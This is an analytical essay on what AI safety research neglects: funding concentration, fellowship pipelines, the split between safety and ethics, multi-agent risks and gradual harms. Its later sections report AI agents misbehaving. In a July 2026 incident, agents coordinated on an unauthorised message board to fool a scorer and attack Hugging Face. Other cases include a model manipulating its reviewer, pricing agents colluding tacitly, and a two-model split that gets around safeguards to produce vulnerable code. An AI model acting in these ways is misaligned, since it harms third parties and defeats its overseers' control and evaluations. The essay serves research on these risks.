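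Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used the 2024 dataset as part of a much larger comparison. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used language models to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, a broad category that included bias, privacy and policy. Of these, 383 came from the companies and 795 from the universities. For most of the analysis, they divided each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

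By this measure, companies devoted a larger share of their generative AI papers to safety and reliability (about 16%) than universities did (12%). Company papers are also cited more. Across all generative AI research, they averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers, so what companies choose to study affects what other researchers read and build on.

Companies' influence comes mostly from aligning models and from testing and evaluating them, work that happens largely before release. Research on ethics and bias comes mostly from universities. Strauss and colleagues had two language models look through the testing papers and found that only about 15–35% dealt in any depth with systems in use, with roughly equal proportions for companies and universities.

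### What goes unstudied after release

Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words linked to eight areas to see how much research deals with problems that arise once people use a system. The table shows their paper counts, and rates based on the totals of 3,578 university papers and 1,527 company papers.

| Area | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers |
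|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical settings | 53 | 9 | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 28 | 24 | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and addictive features | 16 | 6 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 15 | 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

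Allowing for overlaps, these areas account for about 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. Companies do publish very little on them, but the contrast with universities is smaller than Strauss and colleagues suggest when they conclude that companies severely neglect the risks of deployed systems. The contrast comes almost entirely from medicine, misinformation and finance. Companies devote twice as large a share of their papers as universities do to getting models to state facts correctly, and factual errors are a fault that customers notice. The two groups publish nearly equal shares on persuasion and sycophancy, and the remaining difference is meaningless because there are only six company papers.

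The keyword search is also crude. It counts any paper that mentions finance, even one that just applies a language model to financial text, and only 18% of the finance papers were about safety. It probably misses medical papers that use the word "patients" but never mention a hospital or clinician. A paper can also match one of these topics without observing a system in use, so the share of papers that really study deployment could be well below 4%.

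Some gaps are clear despite these problems. None of the papers that matched the behavioural keywords covered addiction to AI systems or the relationships people form with them. Meanwhile, families were suing Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, alleging that its products were addictive by design and had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Only four papers in the collection examined moderation and filtering, although companies rely on both to keep their products safe.

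Strauss and colleagues first blame commercial incentives. A detailed study of how a product manipulates or misleads people could become evidence in a lawsuit or drive customers away, so the companies best placed to do the research have the most to lose by publishing it. They also blame the field's concern with existential risk, which draws attention to what a model might do on its own rather than what a business does with it.

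Their data can't separate these causes. Academics have no product to protect, yet universities published hardly more than companies on persuasion and addiction. Access to data probably explains much of this. Companies hold the conversation logs, incident reports and records of how they tuned their models, while outsiders work from public tests, news reports and a few released collections of chats. If so, companies' incentives still matter, but mostly because they affect what companies withhold from others. Companies sometimes publish what they see. Anthropic has reported on criminals misusing Claude and built a tool called Clio that analyses conversations while protecting users' privacy. When Strauss and colleagues wrote, though, Clio covered only people using Anthropic's own app, not businesses that reach the model through other software.

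Companies don't publish all their work, and Strauss and colleagues left system cards out of their count. They found some evidence that published research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may have held work back for competitive reasons. A better reason for secrecy, given by Delaney and colleagues, is that publishing details of defences against misuse would help attackers get round them. This convincingly explains missing papers on cyber defences or on filters for questions about weapons. It does little to explain the missing work on dependence, sycophancy or bad medical advice, because an attacker would gain almost nothing from learning how often a chatbot's users become attached to it.

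## How funding, training and professional communities narrow the field

Company incentives can't fully explain the gaps in published research, because university researchers leave many of the same gaps. A student entering AI safety has to find a funder, a training programme and a mentor, and then finish a paper in time for the next job application. Sensible choices at each step can still lead most newcomers to the same few subjects.

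### Doable problems and bandwagons

The sociologist Joan Fujimura described a similar process in cancer research, beginning with her 1986 doctoral thesis. She asked why so many laboratories had turned to cancer genetics within a few years. Her explanation starts with the "doable problem", which requires three levels of work to fit together. Researchers must be able to do the experiments, their laboratory must have the staff and equipment to support them, and funders, journals and colleagues must want the result. An important question can fail at any of these levels.

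Cancer researchers had long worked in separate specialties, such as viruses, chemicals or radiation. By the early 1980s they shared a theory that cancer begins when certain normal genes change, and they had standard techniques for cutting and copying DNA. Fujimura called this combination a package. A laboratory that had spent years on cancer-causing chemicals could now study which genes the chemicals altered, and its students could learn the techniques quickly. In what Fujimura called a bandwagon, agencies funded the work, young researchers trained in it and suppliers sold materials for it, each partly because the others were doing so.

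She argued that a theory's merits don't by themselves explain how fast people adopt it, not that this theory was wrong. The bandwagon did produce results. The drug imatinib, which American regulators approved in 2001, blocks the product of a cancer gene and turned one usually fatal leukaemia into a manageable disease.

Much of AI safety fits this account. A student of interpretability can download an open model, run published tools on it and submit the results to a conference whose reviewers know the method. A student who wants to study how AI concentrates power has no comparable set of tools and venues, and will struggle to find a machine-learning reviewer who can judge the work.

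### Where the money comes from

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers thirteen philanthropic funders of AI safety, including Manifund itself. Many of its figures are estimates based on public information.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
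| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven others | 32 | 138 |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the money in 2025 and will supply about 54% in 2026. The five largest funders will supply 89% in 2026. The shares are approximate because some funders give to others on the list, so some money may be counted twice. Coefficient's totals also include some money for catastrophic risks other than AI. The table leaves out what companies spend on their own safety staff.

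There are fewer independent donors than funders. Coefficient's money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main round for 2026, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supplied the rest. Both men are also backing Lightcone Commons, a new fund that expects to grant about $45 million in its first round. A grantee with many funders may therefore still depend on a few donors. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences among that research organisation's main backers, and all three are on Manifund's list.

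Manifund marks none of the five largest funders as open to general applications. Coefficient usually finds projects through its own research, though it also issues calls on set topics. In September 2026 it launched a programme for new organisations that automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. This is reasonable for a fund set up to prevent catastrophes, but someone who wants to study discrimination by chatbots must look elsewhere, and most of the money on the list comes from funders with similar aims.

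Concentrated funding doesn't have to narrow the choice of subjects, though. Macroscopic's priorities include AI welfare and cooperation between advanced AI systems, subjects on which the main conferences have published very little. A single donor can also start funding a neglected area faster than a committee that needs to agree.

Funders' preferences also change, and published research doesn't always follow. A LessWrong analysis cited in Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* found that 68% of the $28 million Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) granted for technical safety in 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a donor to an interdisciplinary training programme noted that large funders had been moving away from interpretability and agent foundations. Yet interpretability is still the largest subject at the conferences. Funding probably influences which organisations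 exist more than it influences which papers their staff and students submit.

Government funding could broaden the field, but some of it includes money from private donors and companies. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million in the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. According to the institute, the project's first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and funded 60 projects in fields including mathematics and economics. That is a wider mix than most safety funding attracts, although every project still has to be about alignment.

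### From fellowship to job

Many newcomers enter the field through fellowships, which are short, paid research placements with a mentor. The largest, MATS, had trained 446 fellows under more than 100 mentors by early 2026, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. Its 12-week summer programme offers a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. The mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, and government and nonprofit groups.

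Applicants to AI safety fellowships often need prior research experience. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) describes applying with references from a manager at a red-teaming internship and a professor who had supervised a first-author paper on another subject. People with this kind of background already know how to run experiments on models and are likely to choose projects that use those skills.

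The mentors then decide much of what fellows can work on. MATS's page *Anthropic* describes a stream run by the company's staff, in which mentors pitch projects and match fellows to them, though fellows can pitch ideas too. The work usually leads to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author. *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026* describes a similar arrangement in Anthropic's own programme, where mentors present ideas for four-month empirical projects that fit the company's priorities.

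Each programme also expects a finished product. *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* reports that most fellows at Pivotal complete a paper or report of 10 to 20 pages. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) reports that each fellow in OpenAI's programme, which began in September 2026, must produce a substantial output, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. OpenAI prefers empirical work and lists ethics and privacy-preserving methods among its priorities, but it gives fellows no access to its internal systems. Its fellows can therefore attack or measure a model more easily than they can study its effects on users.

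These conditions make a problem doable in Fujimura's sense. The mentor has already checked that the experiments are feasible, the programme pays for the computing, and reviewers and employers know how to judge the result. A question that needs two years of interviews would take too long even if it met the other conditions. Mentors who favour short projects aren't necessarily ignoring important work, since a beginner with 12 weeks is better off finishing a small project than starting a huge one. But a field that recruits this way will get many small projects.

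Hiring reinforces the pattern. Over 80% of Anthropic's first cohort of fellows produced papers, and more than 40% later joined the company full time. About 80% of MATS alumni work in AI safety or security. These are the programmes' own figures, and some alumni would have found such jobs anyway. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which introduces a dataset of more than 600 alumni, lists as an open question which fellowships are the strongest routes into particular laboratories.

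For *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, posted on LessWrong in December 2026, Garg collected the public lists of projects and mentors from MATS, Pivotal, SPAR and AI Safety Camp and labelled each entry with its research themes. He had already read many project descriptions during months of applying, mostly without success, for research jobs in AI safety. He treats each project as a senior researcher's bet on what new people should learn, and uses the combined lists to see where the field is placing its bets.

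Counting the projects that mentors offer is a good way to look for gaps early, because a project list appears months or years before the resulting papers. But the count doesn't show how many people work on each project, since a mentor may take five fellows for one and none for another. A project can also belong to several themes at once. Of the 137 projects SPAR listed for spring 2026, one on detecting deceptive behaviour inside a model is labelled alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability. The same list includes a project on screening orders for synthetic DNA, a subject that hardly appears at the main AI conferences.

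Some programmes have tried to widen their range. MATS planned to reduce the dominance of interpretability and support mentors in AI governance, according to its *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. For winter 2027, its *Find your fit in AI safety research* describes seven tracks, including biosecurity, strategy and theory. MATS says the theory track favours lasting conceptual progress over experimental results on current models. Anthropic has added a track on economics and policy that covers labour markets and social resilience, according to Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026*. GovAI fellows choose their own projects, according to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025).

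Good mentors can also lead fellows to unexpected findings, even on topics chosen by a company's staff. Anthropic describes a short empirical project on "subliminal learning", in which a model that had been given a fondness for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. Misalignment spread in the same way, though only when both models shared the same base model. Careful filtering of the data did not prevent this, so ordinary checks on training data would miss the danger.

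### Interpretability as a bandwagon

Interpretability shows how a bandwagon can both help and harm a field. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how, in 2023, researchers found that concepts seemed to correspond to combinations of neurons, not single ones. They used smaller AI systems to map the combinations, and the work attracted tens of millions of dollars. But by 2024 and 2025, different teams had mapped the same model and got different results, and a feature that seemed to represent God could respond to unrelated text. Attempts to use the maps for practical jobs such as lie detection mostly did no better than simpler methods.

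In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded with *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announcing that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems where experiments could show whether a method was working. In 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that the field had misread some of its founding evidence. He estimated that about 90% of neurons' responses in one open model have a single main job, often with small related ones. Some OpenAI staff called this a historic result, while several interpretability researchers were less impressed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected the reactions in *I Can See Everything*, thought it was important but far from solving interpretability.

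Defenders of concentration can point to how quickly the field corrected itself. Several teams had to map the same models before anyone could see that their maps conflicted, and shared tools let others check each new idea. If twenty groups had each worked on a different subject, their mistakes might have lasted longer. Critics can reply that if Cammarata is right, much of the field spent years accepting a mistaken premise, as he says he did himself. Both points are sound, but neither shows that interpretability deserves a third of safety papers. The benefits of a shared method probably grow quickly with the first few dozen researchers and more slowly after that, while each extra recruit still leaves one fewer researcher for other subjects.

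### Two networks of co-authors

Safety researchers also choose whom to work with, and those choices separate them from the people who study AI's effects on society. Roytburg and Miller measured this separation in 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They selected the papers using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then a check with a language model. Of these papers, 2,874 had only safety keywords, 2,959 had only ethics keywords and 609 had both.

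They then built a network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers, linking co-authors. Of the collaborations they classified, 83.1% were within one field. Of those involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%. (Both are lower than the overall figure because a cross-field collaboration lowers both fields' rates but counts only once in the total.) If people had picked co-authors regardless of field, about half of the collaborations would have been within one field.

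The gap is real, but the 83.1% figure may overstate it. About 51% of the authors in the network had used keywords from both fields somewhere in their papers. The three percentages are exactly consistent if the calculation covers only two groups, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have either excluded these mixed authors or assigned each to one field. They also didn't compare safety and ethics with another pair of neighbouring fields. Researchers in computer vision and language processing probably also write mostly with people in their own field, and few people would describe those two fields as split.

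To see who connects the two fields, Roytburg and Miller also found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author. The best-connected 5% of authors, about 230 people, appear in 88.1% of these chains, and the top 1%, about 46 people, appear in 58%. The paper's abstract attributes more than 85% of the links to 5% of papers, but the results are for 5% of authors.

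To test how fragile these links are, they removed the best-connected authors in stages. They also repeated the analysis with the safety and ethics labels shuffled at random, to see what result the network's structure would produce by itself.

| Best-connected authors removed | Collaborations within one field | Chains through the top 5% | Chains through the top 5%, labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
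| 0 | 83.1% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| 100 | 85.8% | 81.8% | 77.5% |
| 200 | 89.7% | 50.8% | 47.5% |

Roytburg and Miller conclude that the conversation between AI safety and ethics depends on a few individuals, but their results are weak evidence about these two fields in particular. Any network in which a few people write very large numbers of papers would produce similar results. They stress that the share of chains through the top 1% of authors falls to zero after 100 authors are removed. It also falls to zero when the labels are shuffled, probably because removing 100 people removes nearly everyone in a group of 46. The share for the top 5% is high, but it is almost the same with shuffled labels.

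The second column is better evidence. As Roytburg and Miller removed more of the prolific authors, the remaining researchers worked more within their own field, so the best-connected people account for a disproportionate share of collaboration between the fields. If a few dozen of them retired or changed subject, joint work would become rarer. Another test found a moderate gap, with 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship also misses people who read and cite each other's work without writing together.

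### Whose harm counts as a catastrophe

Silva and Oduro argue that the boundary between the fields also determines whose injuries count as a catastrophe for everyone and whose count merely as bias. They draw on the Jamaican writer Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the prosperous white man, as if he stood for all of humanity. They think the definition of AI safety works in a similar way.

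In 2023, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described AI safety as an epistemic community, a group whose members share methods, funders and a commitment to preventing long-term and catastrophic risks. This community developed mainly outside universities and has its own vocabulary and sources. Members of such a group can agree on what counts as a catastrophe without consulting people who would disagree.

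Silva gives the example of frontier safety frameworks, most of which have no threshold that would make a company act if its model systematically disadvantaged Black people in housing, employment or criminal justice. But NVIDIA's framework sends "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an independent ethics committee, and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. These two frameworks show that companies can include such harms, so practical difficulty is a weak excuse for the others.

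Another explanation is that the frameworks exclude discrimination because its harm is gradual, which is probably also why OpenAI's criteria excluded persuasion. If so, the victims' race plays no part in the decision. Silva and Oduro could answer that the bias enters through the choice of criteria, because harm to Black communities usually builds up through thousands of separate decisions by hospitals, employers and police. Their counts of papers fit both explanations. A sudden and deadly AI risk that threatened only one minority would test which is right, since criteria that are neutral about the victims would include it.

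Silva and Oduro also cite Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace some of the ideas behind AI safety to the eugenics movement. This history may help explain who joined the field and what they took for granted. It can't show that the danger of losing control of AI is imaginary, because people with bad ideas about other things can still be right about this danger.

The boundary affects other groups too. In spring 2026 a contractor mapped AI safety organisations for MATS and published personal impressions as *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026). One entry was on the Human Line Project, which collects accounts of "AI psychosis", mental breakdowns linked to chatbots. The contractor thought of safety as preventing extinction first and the loss of freedom second, and admitted to feeling dismissive of the project and embarrassed about it. This is one person's reaction, but anyone mapping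 a field makes many such judgements about what belongs in it.

Some insiders worry about the same habit. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 17 prominent safety experts, who named insularity as one of the community's biggest mistakes. The insularity was partly deliberate, because many in the community feared that public alarm about superintelligence would start a race to build it, and that campaigning on everyday concerns would push extinction risk out of legislation.

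The simplest defence of the boundary between AI safety and AI ethics is that fields specialise. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score 3,536 safety and ethics papers on how far they engaged with the other field and combined its ideas with their own. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scoring also covers papers that never mention the other field. A paper on filtering training data has no particular reason to discuss the politics of AI ethics, so most of the 95.4% is probably ordinary specialisation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also see advantages in separation, which lets researchers avoid disputes about values that they can't settle and preserves independent lines of inquiry that a forced merger might weaken.

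A related reply is that ethics researchers already study the harms that safety researchers leave out, including harm to Black communities. This answers the claim that nobody studies these harms well, but it is a weaker answer to Silva and Oduro's complaint about consequences. Crossing a threshold in a frontier safety framework can stop a company from releasing a model, while a paper at an ethics conference usually can't.

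Safety researchers have reasons for not taking on more of this work. Roytburg and Miller call one the scoping argument, which is that calls for justice or inclusion are often too general for an engineer to act on. In Fujimura's terms, they aren't yet doable problems. Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has also argued that once everyone is extinct, no other issue will matter. That is a strong reason to make preventing extinction a high priority if extinction is reasonably likely and research can prevent it, but it doesn't show that every additional researcher should work on it.

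Specialisation works least well for problems that both fields share. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both fields study transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, and they warn that separate groups may reinvent each other's tools. Ethics research found that toxicity filters disadvantage speakers of African American English, but the engineers who build and train the filters have to correct the fault.

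## Failures that arise between many AI systems

Most safety research tests one model at a time, and only 19 safety papers at the main conferences in six years dealt mainly with the risks of AI systems interacting. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls such risks "systematically underappreciated and understudied" and gives two reasons. Few groups of advanced agents were in use at the time, and researchers had not yet solved the simpler problem of making a single agent safe. But solving that problem would not be enough, because agents that each pass their own tests can still do harm together.

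### Two pricing agents that pass their tests

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each buys fuel at €1.50 a litre, and together they sell 10,000 litres a day. If they charge the same price, they split the sales evenly, and if one is five cents cheaper, it sells 9,000 litres. Each owner hands pricing to an AI agent and instructs it to earn as much as possible over time and never to contact the competitor. The table shows the daily profits.

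| | B charges €1.70 | B charges €1.65 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges €1.70** | A earns €1,000, B earns €1,000 | A earns €200, B earns €1,350 |
| **A charges €1.65** | A earns €1,350, B earns €200 | A earns €750, B earns €750 |

Before switching the agent on, A's owner tests it against a recording of B's past prices. In this test, cutting the price always increases profit, whatever B charged, so the agent cuts. The agent passes because it looks competitive and contacts nobody, and B's agent passes the same test.

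Once both agents are running, each can react to the other. If B's agent matches any cut the next day and keeps the lower price, A gains €350 on the first day of a cut and loses €250 on every day after that, so it is worse off by the third day. Both agents can learn this from experience and leave the price at €1.70. Drivers then pay €500 a day more than they would at €1.65, although neither agent has broken a rule or failed at its task. The owners' test missed this because it used a recording, which doesn't respond to price cuts.

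Something similar may have happened in Germany, where many petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite research that found a 28% rise in margins over wholesale prices in markets with two competing stations. Those algorithms were much simpler than today's AI agents, which suggests that the problem doesn't require advanced AI.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

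Hammond and colleagues sort such failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to follow American driving conventions, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another to follow Indian ones, under which they pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The experiment shows that two sensible conventions can clash, but not how often this would happen, since the clash was built into the training. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication between agents to solve many such problems.

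Conflict occurs when agents with different but overlapping goals end up with a result that could be better for some of them without being worse for any. GovSim tests for this by having groups of language models share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of the 15 models tested in 2024 kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. Newer models may do better, but more capable agents still have an incentive to take more than their fair share, and they could be better at exploiting one another.

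Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, as at the petrol stations. If the players were two fishing crews and no drivers were involved, the same table of profits would describe a conflict, in which earning 1,000 each would be the success and earning 750 each the failure. A test of how well agents cooperate therefore can't show whether they are safe unless it also covers the people their cooperation affects.

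Collusion could also undermine safety methods that use one AI system to check another. Hammond and colleagues trained a small model on 120 invented documents that mentioned ways of tricking language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible. The model tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when it expected another model to do the scoring, and in none when it expected a human.

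Groups of AI systems can also have abilities that their members lack. In another experiment, an attacker split the job of writing vulnerable code between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model with few. Each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, but together they succeeded 43% of the time. A developer who tested only the capable model would have had good reason to think it was safe.

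### Critch's ranking and the reply to it

Some researchers had argued years earlier that the field concentrated too much on single systems. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), the AI researcher Andrew Critch scored ten areas on how much they would help prevent AI risks comparable to human extinction and on how neglected they were. He also forecast how neglected each would be in 2030. He called the scores entirely subjective.

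| Research area | Simplest setting it applies to | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability (making AI systems and their makers answerable) | Many people, many AIs | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | One person, one AI | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (combining many people's preferences into one decision) | Many people, one AI | 7 | 5 | 4 |
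| Fairness | Many people, one AI | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Human-robot interaction | One person, one AI | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Minimising side effects | One person, one AI | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | No people, one AI | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning (training several systems together by reward) | No people, many AIs | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning (inferring what people want) | One person, one AI | 1 | 1 | 0 |
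| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | No people, one AI | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The ranking gives little support to multi-agent research as such. Critch thought that training many systems together would mostly help companies deploy fleets of fast-moving machines, and that even teaching them to cooperate might help them exclude humans. He wanted more work on systems that answer to many people. Multiplying his scores for helpfulness and for neglect in 2020, which he didn't do, puts accountability first with 56, interpretability second with 48 and multi-agent reinforcement learning eighth with 8. He forecast that interpretability would soon be less neglected, and it is now the largest subject at the conferences.

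He gave low scores to robustness and preference learning because companies need them to sell products and will fund them anyway. He thought more research there would mainly bring deployment forward, but research on accountability could show lawmakers that a demand is technically feasible, making it harder for companies to dismiss it as impossible.

Critch also pointed out that safety becomes more demanding when society uses AI at scale. If people run some AI operation a million times, being just 55% sure that none of the runs ends in catastrophe requires about 99.99994% confidence in each, since 0.9999994^1,000,000 is about 0.55. A thousand test runs without a failure are far too few to justify that confidence. They rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%, and a 0.3% rate would mean about 3,000 failures in a million runs. This problem comes from the number of runs alone, even if the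 systems never interact.

In the comments on the post, Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, questioned whether the many-sided problems needed a separate technical field. He argued that if developers can make an AI system serve one person, the same methods can make it serve a company or a government. AI systems that represent different people could then deal with one another through existing institutions such as markets and democracies. Those institutions will need to improve, but he doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do that work.

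Critch replied that giving everyone a loyal and powerful assistant would not by itself make society healthier, and might speed up its decline. He thought AI systems also had to fit into society, by being transparent and visibly fair to people other than their users. Another commenter added that nobody could know in advance whether AI agents would need the same rules as people, so it made sense to study how they behave together.

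Hammond and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and lets its user choose later. If many people did this, the booking system would collapse, even though each assistant would be perfectly aligned with its user. Christiano's answer works well here, because restaurants could start charging deposits. It works less well if the harm spreads faster than people can write new rules, or if nobody can see it. The petrol stations are a harder case for him, because competition law may not cover agents that keep prices high without communicating. The remedy would probably still be legal, but regulators would need technical methods to detect the collusion. The dispute therefore depends mostly on how quickly institutions can adapt, and neither side offered much evidence about that.

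### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, each meant to work alone. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

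Many of the agents had an impossible task, because the test's designers estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken into by the permitted route. Some agents looked for ways to cheat, came across one another, and began working out how to fool the automated scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find clues there about how the scorer worked.

The agents organised themselves extensively. One handed out hundreds of assignments. When agents were close to running out of budget, others recruited them for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. The group reached several goals that, according to Wijk and colleagues, even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. The agents also sometimes coordinated badly. For example, one announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when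 none came.

Hammond and colleagues had anticipated parts of this 17 months earlier. They warned that groups of agents could overcome limits that held for each member, and they recommended testing whether models override safeguards when they work together. But they called the idea of goals emerging at the level of a group "somewhat speculative", and they knew of no case among advanced AI agents. They could not have told OpenAI when or where an attack would happen. Cotra, whose job involves looking for such behaviour, titled her post on the blog Planned Obsolescence *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

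Ordinary failures of security and alignment explain much of the attack. OpenAI failed to isolate the agents, which had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. If the company had closed those channels, the agents could not have organised on this scale. The agents were also individually misaligned. Many were trying to cheat before they met any others, and those that joined the attack recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. Agents that reported that a task was impossible and stopped would have had no reason to attack anyone.

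Neither failure fully explains why so many agents joined in. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part, partly from a general inclination to help their peers. An OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain situations, which might explain why they treated requests from strangers as instructions. The investigators did not examine this possibility. If this explanation is right, a trait that developers want in a team of agents became dangerous in an unplanned group. A test of one agent would be unlikely to reveal that danger, but a test that gave many copies an impossible task and some way to communicate might have done so.

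Better security would probably have prevented this attack, but Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. That is as much a reason to improve alignment as to do multi-agent research. Multi-agent research is needed more for estimating how much harm to expect, because a developer who assumes that each agent will fail separately will badly underestimate the damage a thousand of them can do.

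The investigation ran into a multi-agent problem. There was far too much data for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They noticed no lies, but they could not rule out that the model had given them a misleading picture of what its own copies had done.

### Multi-agent risk in the 2026 Singapore Consensus

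The Singapore Consensus now treats interactions between agents as a subject of its own. The 2026 edition, which grew out of a meeting two months before the attack, lists adversarial testing of several agents together among its research priorities. In a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, Bengio and colleagues set out ten principles. The sixth, multi-agent stability, is resilience against failures caused by interactions between agents, such as errors that spread from one agent to the next or feedback loops that make them worse.

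Under this principle, developers should set rules for how agents delegate work and share information, and should analyse how errors could spread. Even if each agent has passed its own evaluation, the companies that deploy them should test how the agents behave together, which the petrol station owners did not do.

Some companies already limit how AI agents interact. Anthropic's system for managing agents caps how many can run at once and how far they can pass tasks down a chain. Tencent Cloud runs each agent on its own operating system kernel so that one failure can't spread through a shared machine. These measures are sensible, but they work only within one company's system. Testing agents from competing companies together is harder, because the companies may not want to expose their products to one another.

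Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that multi-agent stability is among the least developed of the ten principles and call multi-agent governance "a pressing challenge". They limit the companion report to agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning. It leaves out agents that work as designed but pursue the wrong goals, as well as harm that spreads through society to people not involved in an agent's operation. The report therefore excludes the petrol station case, in which both agents work as designed and drivers are harmed.

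## Gradual harms to people and institutions

Safety agendas mostly prepare for sudden events with a countable toll, such as an epidemic from an engineered virus. They are poorly suited to harm that builds up slowly across millions of people. Drivers who overpay at the two petrol stations, for example, lose five cents on every litre, and no single day's loss would make anyone investigate.

### Why slow harm escapes notice

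Slow harm has no obvious point at which a developer's safety framework would require action. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk that no single agent or event causes. In its example, companies use AI for more and more work until people can no longer earn enough to live on. Much of the risk management then has to address how society adopts AI and how people meet their needs, but most safety researchers work on the models.

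Often nobody is clearly responsible for these harms. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) maps how six AI systems were built and run in countries ranging from the United States to China. Features that support authoritarian rule appeared in systems from both democracies and autocracies. Some of the systems ran under a central authority, such as a security service, with little formal oversight. In others, the work was split among so many organisations that none was accountable for the whole system.

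Slow harms also have causes older than AI. Chatbots answer questions that people once answered by clicking through to a news site, which probably speeds up the decline of journalism, but newspapers were already in trouble. As a hypothetical example, if newsroom jobs were falling by 4% a year before chatbots and by 6% a year after, the extra two points could come from chatbots or from a weak advertising market. To tell these apart, a researcher would need a comparison, such as a similar country where few people use chatbots, whereas a researcher who tricks a model into explaining how to make a poison can show the problem without one.

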